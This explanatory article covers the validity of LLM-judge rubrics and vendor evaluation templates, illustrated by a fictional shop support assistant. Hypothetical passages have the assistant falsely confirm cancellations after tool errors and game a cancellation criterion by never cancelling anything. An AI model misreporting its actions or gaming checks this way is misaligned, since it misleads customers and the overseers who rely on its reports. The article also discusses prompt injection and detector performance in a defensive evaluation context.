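# General-purpose and task-specific rubrics for language-model judges: what their scores can and cannot show

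## Judges, rubrics and what makes a score valid

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output against stated criteria. Companies that build products on language models use these judges because the outputs are open-ended. A shop's chatbot may answer the same question in a hundred different ways, most of them fine, so a program can't check the answers against one correct string. Older automatic metrics count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer, which works poorly when good answers share few words. People grade these answers better, but they are too slow and expensive to read every conversation.

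The written criteria and their scale form the judge's rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that the idea comes from educational measurement. Vendors of evaluation software supply some rubrics as templates for any product, covering such questions as whether a reply is toxic, leaks personal data or is helpful. Teams write other rubrics themselves, for one feature or even one test case. Which kind a team should trust depends on what conclusions each kind's scores can support. Working that out requires understanding how a judge arrives at a score and what would make the score right.

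### From prompt to verdict

A program assembles the judge's prompt from an instruction to act as a grader, the rubric, the user's question or the whole conversation, the output to grade, and a format for the verdict. The developer can also add the documents the assistant retrieved, a log of its actions in other software, or other material. The judge returns text, usually a short explanation and then the verdict, and the program extracts the verdict. In this basic set-up the judge has no information about what happened beyond the prompt, so if the action log is missing, the wording of the reply is its only evidence of whether an action took place.

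*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes its prompts in full. The prompt for grading a single answer lists six qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and instructs the judge to write an explanation, then give a rating from 1 to 10. The rubric contains no other guidance, so it doesn't define the difference between, for example, a 6 and a 7.

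A judge's verdict can be a number or a preference. To get a preference, the prompt includes two answers, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. According to the practitioners' guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, comparison gives steadier results for subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness, while grading one answer at a time suits properties that a reply either has or lacks, such as faithfulness to a source document. Comparing every pair of systems also requires many more judgments as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten versions of an assistant make 45 pairs. A live product normally produces one reply per customer, with nothing to compare it to. In that case, the simplest verdict, pass or fail on a stated criterion, is often the most useful because a team can count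 how many real failures the judge caught.

The prompt may include a reference answer. Without one, the judge has to decide what is correct from its own knowledge and the rest of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that a judge could get this wrong even on arithmetic it could do. One question asked for the total price of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, which is $280. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was given two wrong answers to judge, $115 and $295, it wrote out the three correct subtotals, added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When given only the question, it answered $280. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6, and including a reference solution in the prompt reduced it to 3. GPT-4 had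 written the reference itself before it saw the candidate answers, so the gain came from separating solving from grading.

GPT-4's successors handle such arithmetic easily, but no judge, however capable, can work out from general knowledge whether a particular parcel has left a shop's warehouse. Somebody has to put that fact in the prompt, as a record or as a reference answer. References take effort to write and go out of date when the facts change.

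The method's name comes from the same 2023 study. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human graders in 85% of the comparisons where neither side called a tie, while humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. These results are the basis for the paper's summary figure of over 80% agreement with human preferences. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges against MT-Bench's human labels and found raw agreement of 79% to 85%, but chance-corrected agreement of only 0.38 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

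### One criterion at three levels

The example from here on is a fictional support assistant for an online shop. It answers questions about customers' accounts and cancels orders on request. To cancel an order, it calls a piece of the shop's software, the cancellation tool, which returns either success or an error. For every interaction, the shop stores a trace, the full record of the customer's messages, any documents the assistant retrieved, its tool calls and its replies.

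Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 1042. The order shipped yesterday, so the tool returns an error. The right reply tells the customer that the parcel is on its way and offers a return. The team could write a criterion for this situation at three levels of generality:

- general: "the answer is helpful"
- task-specific: "says an order is cancelled only after the cancellation tool reports success"
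- instance-specific: "says order 1042 has shipped and offers a return"

Three possible replies show where the levels give different verdicts. The verdicts are those expected from a judge that applies each criterion as written and has the tool's result in its prompt only at the task-specific level.

| Reply | General | Task-specific | Instance-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 is cancelled and the refund is on its way | Probably pass | Fail | Fail |
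| Sorry, the order could not be cancelled | Hard to predict | Pass | Fail |
| The order has shipped; here is how to return it | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first reply is false, but it is polite, clear and what the customer hoped to read, so a judge that sees only the text has no reason to fail it. The second reply meets the task-specific criterion because it is honest, but it leaves the customer stuck, and only the instance-specific criterion tests for that.

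The levels differ in who supplies the knowledge. With "the answer is helpful", the judge has to supply a notion of help, the shop's return policy and the state of the order. The task-specific criterion includes the rule, and the judge has to find the tool's result in the trace. At the instance-specific level, the team has written in the facts, and the judge does little more than look for two statements. An instance-specific criterion is close to a reference answer in this respect, but it lists what any acceptable reply must contain and leaves the wording open.

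More specific criteria cover fewer conversations. The criterion about order 1042 applies to a single conversation, and it works only in a test case where the team has fixed the order's status beforehand. The task-specific criterion covers every cancellation the shop handles, but not a request from a customer who has forgotten a password.

Researchers use similar sequences of increasingly specific rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of rubric generation, compared judges in four settings: no rubric, five fixed criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many queries share, and criteria specific to each query.

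A rubric's generality is separate from its granularity, though the two are easy to confuse. Chen, Han and colleagues sort rubrics by granularity into holistic (one overall judgment), analytic (several qualities, each with its own score) and atomic (yes-or-no propositions). "Is the answer helpful, yes or no?" is atomic, yet as general as a criterion can be. Replacing a ten-point scale with a yes-or-no question may make the verdicts easier to count, but it adds no information about the specific task.

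### Construct, reliability, validity

The shop wants to know whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. It cannot observe this directly, but it can observe the text of the reply, the tool's result, and whether the customer writes again. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such a quality a construct, the social scientists' word for something unobservable that people infer from observable things through assumptions. Measurement goes wrong when those assumptions are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, American health-care programmes used the cost of care to identify the patients who needed it most. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, a smaller share than the country's health disparities would suggest.

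Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement as the true value plus an error, and it helps to split that error in two:

$$\text{score}_n = \text{true value} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}_n$$

Noise changes from one measurement to the next and averages out over many repeats, but bias stays the same each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, a ruler with its first two centimetres sawn off consistently gives heights that are two centimetres too large. Roughly speaking, reliability is about noise and validity is about bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction when it applies this framework to LLM judges.

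Reliability is how far a judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well evidence supports treating the score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. Poor reliability is itself a reason to doubt validity. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who was scored by a statistical model of teaching effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the scores were reflecting something else.

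High reliability is much weaker evidence about a score's validity than low reliability is. For example, in 100 conversations a customer asks the shop's assistant to cancel an order. The tool succeeds in 90 of them. In the other ten it returns an error, but the assistant says the order is cancelled anyway. The judge's prompt contains only the customer's request, the assistant's reply and the criterion "the answer is helpful". All 100 replies are polite and confirm what the customer wanted, so the judge passes them all, including the ten false confirmations. When the team runs the judge again the next day, it passes all 100 again.

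The judge has caught none of the ten failures, though it is perfectly reliable and a person who looked each order up in the shop's system would agree with it in 90 cases out of 100. Running it five times and taking a majority vote would not help, and neither would a stronger model, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the ten bad replies from the 90 good ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the extreme form of this problem to a thermometer welded to one reading.

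Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but also favoured answers based on their position. Qwen's imbalance was 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time in a test where each answer took each position equally often and an unbiased judge would have scored 50%. Qwen's verdicts were consistent partly because it favoured the same position each time.

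### Validity belongs to a use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the instrument itself, although people commonly speak of a valid test or a validated judge. Evidence gathered for one purpose may therefore be worth little for another. Michael Kane, a later theorist of testing, turned this idea into a procedure in which evaluators write out the claims that lead from the raw responses to the conclusion, then check each one. More ambitious claims need more support.

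The shop might use verdicts on its cancellation criterion in three ways. It might use failures to pick out traces for a member of staff to read. A judge that raises a fair number of false alarms is good enough for that, since the reader will discard them. It might also compare two versions of the assistant. False alarms matter more here, because the comparison will be biased against a version whose style causes more of them. Or it might tell its management that 97% of customers had their problem solved. The verdicts barely support that claim, because the criterion covers one kind of mistake in one kind of request, and nobody has yet counted how many failures the judge misses.

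Messick named two ways for a score to go wrong, and both are easy to find in the shop example. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. The cancellation criterion has this problem if it is used to measure solved problems, because it only checks for false announcements. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something unrelated to the construct affects the score, as when a judge of helpfulness gives higher marks to longer replies. One measure can have both problems, and the criterion "the answer is helpful" probably does.

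Some measurement theorists do not accept Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues mention a rival view, on which an instrument is valid if the attribute itself causes the score. Someone testing a judge can use both views. Under the causal view, the tester can change the attribute and check whether the verdict changes. When these researchers did this, their judges held steady under irrelevant edits at a rate of 0.945 but responded to relevant ones at a rate of only 0.319. Messick's view gives the tester a reason to ask which attribute should be measured, and for whose decision.

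### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. To illustrate each aspect, suppose the shop computes a weekly resolution score, which is the share of conversations that a judge passes on the team's rubric. The team reads this score as the share of customers whose problem the assistant solved.

*Face validity* is whether the scores look plausible. If the cancellation tool was down for two days and the resolution score stayed at 96%, the score is suspect even without statistical analysis. This check is subjective and weak, but a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass other validity checks.

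*Content validity* concerns what the rubric contains, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts. The first is whether people agree on the construct, which they may not. When a customer demands the cancellation of a parcel that has already shipped, "solved" could mean that the customer got what they asked for or that they got the best the shop's policy allows. The team has to choose a definition and write it down. The second is whether the rubric includes everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. A resolution rubric with five items on tone and none on account questions includes items it shouldn't and omits ones it needs. The third is how the items combine. If the score is an average, a warm greeting can make up for a false cancellation in the score even though it doesn't for the customer.

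*Convergent validity* means agreement with another measure of the same thing that people already have some reason to trust. Here, that measure could be the verdicts of experienced support staff who read the same traces with the order system open. A second LLM judge with the same prompt would be a poor choice because it would miss the same tool errors as the first, so the two would agree even when both were wrong. Jacobs and Wallach raise the same problem with reoffending-risk scores that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

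Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early research on LLM judges relied mainly on this one kind of evidence, correlation with human ratings. They doubt that the ratings are a sound basis for validating a judge. In SummEval, a widely used summarization benchmark, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries side by side. Later studies used other scales for their LLM judges (1 to 3 in one, 1 to 100 in another), had them grade summaries singly or in pairs, and in some cases changed or omitted the definition of fluency. Even a high correlation between the human and LLM scores is then hard to interpret. The shop would have a similar problem if its staff had never agreed on what counts as solved.

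*Discriminant validity* is the reverse check, that the score does not track things it isn't meant to measure. The team could take conversations with the same outcome, sort them by the length of the assistant's replies, and compare the pass rates. If long replies pass more often, the judge is partly measuring length. The comparison has to hold the outcome fixed because some correlation with length can be legitimate, since a reply that explains how to return a parcel needs more words than one that fails to.

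*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts outcomes outside the conversation. A customer whose problem is solved has little reason to write again about the same order, so if the score is valid, the conversations that passed should lead to fewer repeat contacts over the following week than the ones that failed. This check works only if repeat contacts were not used in the scoring.

*Hypothesis validity* is close to this, and Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. It concerns whether the score agrees with what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. The shop's staff have found that customers are harder to satisfy once their parcel has shipped than while it is still in the warehouse. If the resolution score is the same for both groups, either the staff or the score is wrong, and most people would check the score first.

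*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on scores. Messick did not want it treated as a separate type of validity, because he thought the consequences were part of what a score means. He also distinguished harm from a faulty measure, which is a problem for the measurer, from harm that follows from an accurate one, which is a problem of policy. Jacobs and Wallach list consequential validity separately, and cite schools where teachers began to teach to the test after districts tied job decisions to test-based scores. Something similar could happen with the support assistant if the team made the cancellation criterion its target and rewrote the assistant's instructions until the pass rate stopped rising. The criterion forbids saying that an order is cancelled before the tool reports success, so an assistant that never cancelled anything and answered every request with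 a link to the help page would pass every time.

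## What toxicity, data-leakage and prompt-injection templates measure

The shop's team could start evaluating with ready-made templates instead of writing its own criteria. Most vendors' catalogues include templates that check for toxic language, leaked personal data, and prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. These checks seem to suit every product because no company wants its assistant to insult customers or reveal their card numbers. A team may therefore use them unchanged, but what they measure depends mostly on what the judge's prompt contains.

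### What the tools supply

In April 2026, LangChain released more than 30 evaluator templates for LangSmith, its commercial platform for testing and monitoring language-model products (Qiao and Talbot, 2026, *Reusable Evaluators and Evaluator Templates in LangSmith*). The templates cover safety and security, response quality, the steps an agent takes, user behaviour, and images and voice. Teams can use them unchanged or customize them. LangSmith's current documentation, *Manage evaluators*, groups them into seven categories, with data leakage and prompt injection under "Security" and content moderation under "Safety".

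Other vendors' lists overlap with this one. Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates* has nine templates for text, among them toxicity, prompt injection, sentiment and the choice of tools. Arthur's *LLM Evaluators* offers a dozen LLM-judge templates for qualities such as relevance, but handles personal data, toxicity and prompt injection with trained classifiers. (The catalogues also contain templates for helpfulness and hallucination, which have different problems.)

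A team can change a definition, such as what counts as toxic, more easily with an LLM judge than with a trained classifier. A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, fitted to many labelled examples of one thing, such as toxic comments. It gives each text a number, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict. The team can move the threshold, but the definition of toxicity comes from the labels, so somebody has to retrain the classifier to treat talk of wounds as normal in a nursing product. An LLM judge's definition is in the prompt, which the team can rewrite in a minute. Arthur recommends classifiers for safety checks because they are faster and cheaper to run at scale.

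Some checks use no model. DataRobot's *PII Leakage* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) searches a reply for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and fails any reply that contains one. The shop's assistant would fail this check whenever it gave out the shop's own email address for returns.

The documentation for LangChain's *OpenEvals*, an open-source package that includes the templates, lists the parts of a conversation that each prompt takes as input. The right-hand column below lists facts the shop would need for a sound verdict but for which the standard prompt has no input.

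| Template | In the judge's prompt | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | User's input, assistant's output | What the product is for |
| Data leakage | User's input, assistant's output | Who is logged in, and whose data the reply contains |
| Prompt injection | User's input | Retrieved documents, tool results, the reply |

A team can add the missing material by editing the prompt. By then it has begun to write its own evaluator.

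### Toxicity

Toxic language is the easiest of the three to judge from text alone. If the shop's assistant calls a customer an idiot, a judge can see the fault in the reply without checking the order records. Arize's *Toxicity*, the documentation for another company's template, counts a text as toxic if it makes hateful statements about people, insults or demeans someone, directs abuse at a person, or threatens or incites harm. The template examines one text at a time, and the team chooses whether that is the customer's message or the assistant's reply. Counting the two separately is useful because angry customers are normal in a support channel, and a combined score will rise after a bad week of deliveries even if the assistant's replies are no worse.

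Toxicity templates can misjudge non-toxic messages that contain toxic-looking words. An older version of Arize's prompt allowed the verdict "non-toxic" only for text that "does not contain any words, sentiments or meaning that could be considered toxic". Under that wording, an assistant for forum moderators fails when it quotes an insult to explain why a post broke the rules. The current template exempts neutral discussion of toxic topics and criticism of someone's ideas or work. A team that switched from the old prompt to the new one could therefore see its measured toxicity rate fall even though its assistant had not changed.

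Datadog's toxicity template has nine categories and by default flags seven of them, including violence, which covers any content that "discusses death, violence, or physical injury". Applied literally, the default setting flags a customer who tells a shop's assistant that a kettle's handle broke and scalded her hand. It also flags the assistant's reply with first-aid advice and a recall notice. The shop can switch the category off, at the risk of missing some real threats. Most of a hospital triage assistant's conversations are like this, so the default setting would flag much of its normal work.

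Dialect is a harder problem, because the bias can come from the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that classifiers trained on several widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels in those collections were skewed in the same direction. The study tested an older generation of classifiers, so a team using an LLM judge would have to test for the bias on its own customers' messages. Until it does, a difference in toxicity rates between two groups of customers could be due to dialect.

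Agreement between LLM judges and reference labels varies widely. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxic posts about AI, gave eight language models its own definition of toxicity, with rules for borderline cases. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.72 with human labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports much lower agreement for Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The reference labels marked about 7.5% of comments as toxic, while Haiku, at its own cut-off, flagged 22.3%, with a kappa of 0.24. When the researchers asked for ratings from 0 to 100 instead, and set the cut-off so that Haiku also flagged 7.5%, kappa rose only to 0.31. So Haiku was flagging too many comments, and often the wrong ones. The two studies used different models and different texts, so the higher figure can't be attributed to the written rules alone.

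Judges do much better on clear cases. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), an automatic check first flagged the conversations where the language model had probably made a mistake. Among the remaining, easier conversations, human readers found only 7 errors in 200 "toxic" verdicts and 4 in 4,800 "non-toxic" ones.

A toxicity score near zero is also weak evidence that a product works well. In a tutorial, Arize runs its toxicity template on a holiday-planning assistant, which could politely recommend a flight that doesn't exist and still score near zero. Arize then tells readers that their application probably has criteria that generic templates can't capture.

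### Data leakage

LangChain illustrates its data-leakage template with a user who asks, "What is my account info?" The reply gives a name, an email address and a full US social security number, and the judge scores it as a leak.

That verdict is right in most products, because an assistant has little reason to print a full social security number, even to its owner, and a shop has little reason to hold one. Without the number, the reply would contain only a name and an email address, which the customer asked for and is entitled to see. It would still meet the template's stated criterion, personal information exposed in the output.

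A data-leakage template mainly checks the type of information disclosed. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, as *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarizes it, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by the type of information and four other things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

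*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) builds test cases by changing one of these parameters at a time. In one set of cases, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and Jordan has given permission to share this. The person asking is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Few people would find all five disclosures equally appropriate, even though the fact disclosed is the same.

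The same thing can happen in the shop. Ana asks where her parcel is going, and the assistant replies, "To 14 Mill Lane." Ben asks the same question about his parcel in another conversation, but a faulty lookup fetches Ana's order, and the assistant gives him the same answer.

| | Working feature | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | Ana | Ben |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
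| Type of information | Delivery address | Delivery address |
| Transmission principle | The account holder asked for it | None that Ana accepted |

The two conversations are word for word the same, so a judge that receives only the input and the output gets the same prompt for both. Apart from noise, it has to give the same verdict on both, and one will be wrong. If it flags every address, it marks a feature that customers use daily as a failure, and if it lets addresses through, it misses the leak of Ben's address.

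A few lines of code can tell the two cases apart by comparing, in the shop's trace, the logged-in customer's account number with the one on each record the assistant fetched. This check passes Ana's conversation and catches Ben's without a language model. It would still miss some leaks. If a couple shares an account, the assistant might tell one of them about a ring the other has ordered as a surprise. Both have the right to log in, so the account numbers match, and the reply contains no name or number that a template would flag.

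*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects to turning contextual integrity into a fixed list of rules because of cases like the ring. *Say Something Else* (2026) adds that people often disagree about what violates privacy. A shop can settle most of its cases by policy, but an assistant that drafts emails for office workers will meet situations that no policy covers. According to *PrivacyAlign* (2026), language models cannot yet judge such situations reliably on their own. Giving the judge several people's annotations of the same scenario brought its verdicts closer to carefully made reference labels.

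Judges do well when they are told explicitly what must stay private. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave its judge a privacy contract for each task. On 50 tasks, the judge agreed with human annotators 92% of the time about whether anything had leaked, with a kappa of 0.83. The study attributes this largely to the clear contracts and to the judge's citing of the leaked content. That explanation is plausible, but the agreement figures alone don't test it. *CI-Work* (2026), which concerns agents inside companies, used a judge to decide whether the agent had used a given piece of context. The judge matched the majority of three annotators 88% of the time. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the annotators had found a use that the judge missed, so a leak count from such a judge is more likely to be too low than too high.

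Templates define their scores differently. Arize defines *PII Detection* as the presence of identifying data anywhere in the text the template receives. If a team includes tool results in that text, nearly every conversation in which the shop's assistant looks up an order will count as a detection. DeepEval, another evaluation tool, uses a language model to extract statements that might contain personal data, and the score is the fraction that contain none. A reply with one leaked card number among ten such statements scores 0.9, while a reply with the same leak among two statements scores 0.5, though the customer is no worse off.

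### How well detectors find personal data

Even the narrower task of spotting personal data is difficult. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 tutoring sessions from a company that had removed personal data with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, and some rules of its own. Of the 4,648 messages with something removed, 3,015 (65%) had lost text that was not personal data, much of it numbers from calculations. More than 99% of the messages flagged as containing a driving-licence number were false alarms. The system also missed 159 names. Simulated examples suggest that a missing capital letter, as in "hey olivia", was enough to make it miss a name.

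Presidio's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was about 0.25 on a benchmark built from these sessions. Six language models with written instructions reached 0.73 to 0.93, and the best of them found about as many of the real items as Presidio did. Most of the gain came from using a language model at all, rather than from mentioning the mathematical setting in the prompt, which Zhou and colleagues emphasize. Gemini 3 Pro's precision was 0.887 with a basic prompt and 0.888 with one that also marked the mathematical passages. GPT-5.2 gained more, from 0.759 to 0.800. The benchmark may favour language models somewhat, because a language model produced its answer key and people checked and corrected a sample.

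Benchmarks define personal information differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two public benchmarks under one written definition per category. In five categories of one benchmark, most of the original labels failed the new definition. One original label marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. With the same outputs, their detector found 92% of the texts with social security numbers according to the new labels and 24% according to the old ones. Two language models that audited a sample of the disputed labels favored the new ones in about 70% of cases, so the new labels are better but still open to dispute.

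An average can also hide the most important failures. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the items in the most sensitive tier, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, deciding which items belong in that tier takes judgment, and agreement on the sensitivity ratings was low, with a kappa of 0.25.

Detection again gets worse on unfamiliar text. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a Qwen language model on two datasets. The model found 92% of the personal data in the familiar set and 79% in the unfamiliar one, while its precision stayed at about 92%. A team that reads only the flagged replies wouldn't notice the drop, because the flags are as reliable as before and the extra misses are in the unflagged replies.

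*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluated a general-purpose detector from OpenAI on 32 datasets. A smaller model overtook it after training on only about 100 to 1,000 labelled examples from the relevant domain.

### Prompt injection

The prompt-injection templates from LangChain and Datadog check the input, so they count attempts. Suppose that in one week 50 people try to talk the shop's assistant into a discount it has no authority to give. A perfect detector would count 50 whether the assistant refused them all or granted them all. A rising count means more attempts or more false alarms, and improving the assistant cannot lower it.

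The count is also incomplete because the assistant processes text from people other than the customer, such as product descriptions by outside sellers. Instructions that arrive through documents or tools are called indirect prompt injection. In these cases the customer's message contains no injection, so a judge that receives only that message cannot detect the attack. A team could run the template on every document and tool result as though a user had typed it, but error rates on one kind of text are weak evidence of error rates on another.

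Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often 15 trained prompt-injection detectors raised false alarms. The study used simulated agent tasks from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present and recorded what the tools returned, so every flag was a false alarm. The detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message that a password had been updated. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 67% of the tool outputs in τ-bench, enough to interrupt 80% of the tasks, though it flagged only about 1% of ordinary emails.

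Success at catching injections in one kind of text didn't carry over to another either. With each detector's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on material from BIPIA, using a separate half of the attacks, as is standard practice, but the texts had the same form as those in the test. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, caught 82% and 100% of the injections with almost no false alarms. Good detectors for this kind of text therefore exist, but scores on a different kind of text don't identify them. Liu also tried two small language models as judges, with the user's request in the prompt, and they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections. All these detection rates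 come from fixed, published attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would lower them.

Harmless text about security also causes false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on the usual test, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught. The detector then flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept the test score above 0.95 and the false-alarm rate on these prompts below 10%. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the shop would probably see a much lower rate, though a company that sells security software might not. Specialist vocabulary also caused false alarms. Two of the detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though for one of them the figure varied widely between training runs.

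Whether the assistant obeyed an injection is a separate question. Shire and Kim exclude it from their benchmark because the answer depends on the model behind the detector. The shop can look for evidence in the assistant's tool calls and replies. A refund or discount that neither the customer's request nor the shop's policy explains is worth investigating, even if no one spotted an injection attempt.

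### Rare failures and false alarms

When leaks are rare, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% can easily flag more harmless replies than leaks. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 100,000 replies in a month and 100 of them leak personal data. The judge flags 90% of the leaks (its true positive rate) and passes 99% of the acceptable replies (its true negative rate). It therefore flags 90 leaks and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable replies. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

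In general, if a proportion $p$ of replies contains the fault,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The same judge gives very different results as the fault becomes rarer:

| Leaks per 100,000 replies | Leaks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
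| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

Vendors' tests tend to look like the top row. Arize reports 93% accuracy for its personal-data template on 40 examples, 24 of which contain personal data. It also reports a 96% detection rate on 150 records that all contain personal data, and acknowledges that precision can't be measured on those records. The first test has only 16 harmless examples, so few that zero false alarms is the most likely result whether a judge's false-alarm rate is 1% or 5%.

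Overall accuracy doesn't show how well the judge detects leaks. The shop's judge is right about 98,991 replies out of 100,000, or 99.0%, but a judge that passed everything would be right about 99.9%. The flag rate is misleading too. The dashboard would show 1.09% of replies leaking data, almost eleven times the true figure. If the number of leaks doubled to 200, the judge would flag 180 of them plus 998 acceptable replies, so total flags would rise by only about 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. A new feature that reads account details back to customers could easily raise the total by more without leaking anything.

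However, the same judge works very well for choosing which replies to read. The 1,089 replies it flagged contain 90 leaks, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one.

Precision improves quickly as the false-alarm rate falls. At a rate of 0.1%, the shop would have about 100 false alarms and a precision of 47%. Hsu and Berlin tuned detectors to this false-alarm rate on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, but separately for each type of identifier. Their own detector covers twelve types, so up to 1.2% of all conversations would trigger a false alarm if the alarms fell on different conversations. The shop could also run a second check on only the flagged replies. Comparing account numbers would clear most of the cases in which customers had received their own data.

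### When a template is a sound choice

A template works best for a fault that is visible in the text and would be a fault whoever received it. For example, an assistant that answers public questions about opening hours and has no access to accounts should never print anyone's card number, so its team can reasonably treat any card number as a leak. The shop's assistant does have access to accounts, so its team would do better to limit the template to a short list, such as full card numbers and social security numbers, and leave delivery addresses to the account comparison. A template also works well for insults to customers, provided the judge grades only the reply. A security team can reasonably use a prompt-injection template to count how often people try, as long as nobody presents the count as a measure of how well the assistant resists.

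The team also needs labelled examples to measure both kinds of error on its own traffic. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined three statistics that teams can compute from a judge's verdicts without labels, and found that none of them isolates the judge's errors. Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately. The judge studied was wrong on 4.7% of items overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the items it should have rejected and rejected only 0.1% of those it should have accepted. A random sample of 500 of the shop's replies would contain, on average, half a leak, so the team can use ordinary replies to estimate the true negative rate but will need known past leaks or realistic invented ones to estimate the true positive rate.

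The precision needed depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If a member of staff reads it, 8% is tolerable for something as serious as a leak, though it means reading about 1,100 replies a month. If the software blocks it, 90 leaks a month are stopped, but 999 customers don't get an answer they were entitled to. Blocking is probably worthwhile for full card numbers but probably not for delivery addresses, especially when comparing two account numbers would detect those leaks better.

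## What general quality scores miss

Most catalogues also contain quality templates, which score whether a reply is helpful, relevant, correct or free of hallucinations (statements the model made up). These scores seem closer to showing whether the assistant solved the customer's problem, which is what the shop wants to know. But each template compares only two or three texts with one another, so it misses any failure that doesn't show up in that comparison.

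### What each template compares

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first search a company's documents for relevant passages and then put those passages in the model's prompt. Several quality templates use the retrieved text as their standard. The documentation for LangChain's OpenEvals package specifies what each template compares. The right-hand column below adds an example of a failure the template can miss.

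| Template | Comparison | A failure that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Reply with question | A false answer to the question |
| Answer relevance | Reply with question | A false answer that stays on topic |
| Retrieval relevance | Retrieved text with question | A bad reply written from good documents |
| Groundedness | Reply with retrieved text | A true statement that doesn't answer the question |
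| Hallucination | Reply with question and, optionally, retrieved text | A claim copied from an outdated document |
| Correctness | Reply with question and, optionally, a reference answer | A claimed action that never happened |

In LangChain's examples, two templates produce opposite verdicts on the same reply. A user asks where the first president of a fictional country was born, and the reply gives only the president's name. The helpfulness template fails it for not answering the question. The groundedness template, whose prompt doesn't include the question, passes it because a retrieved document supports the name.

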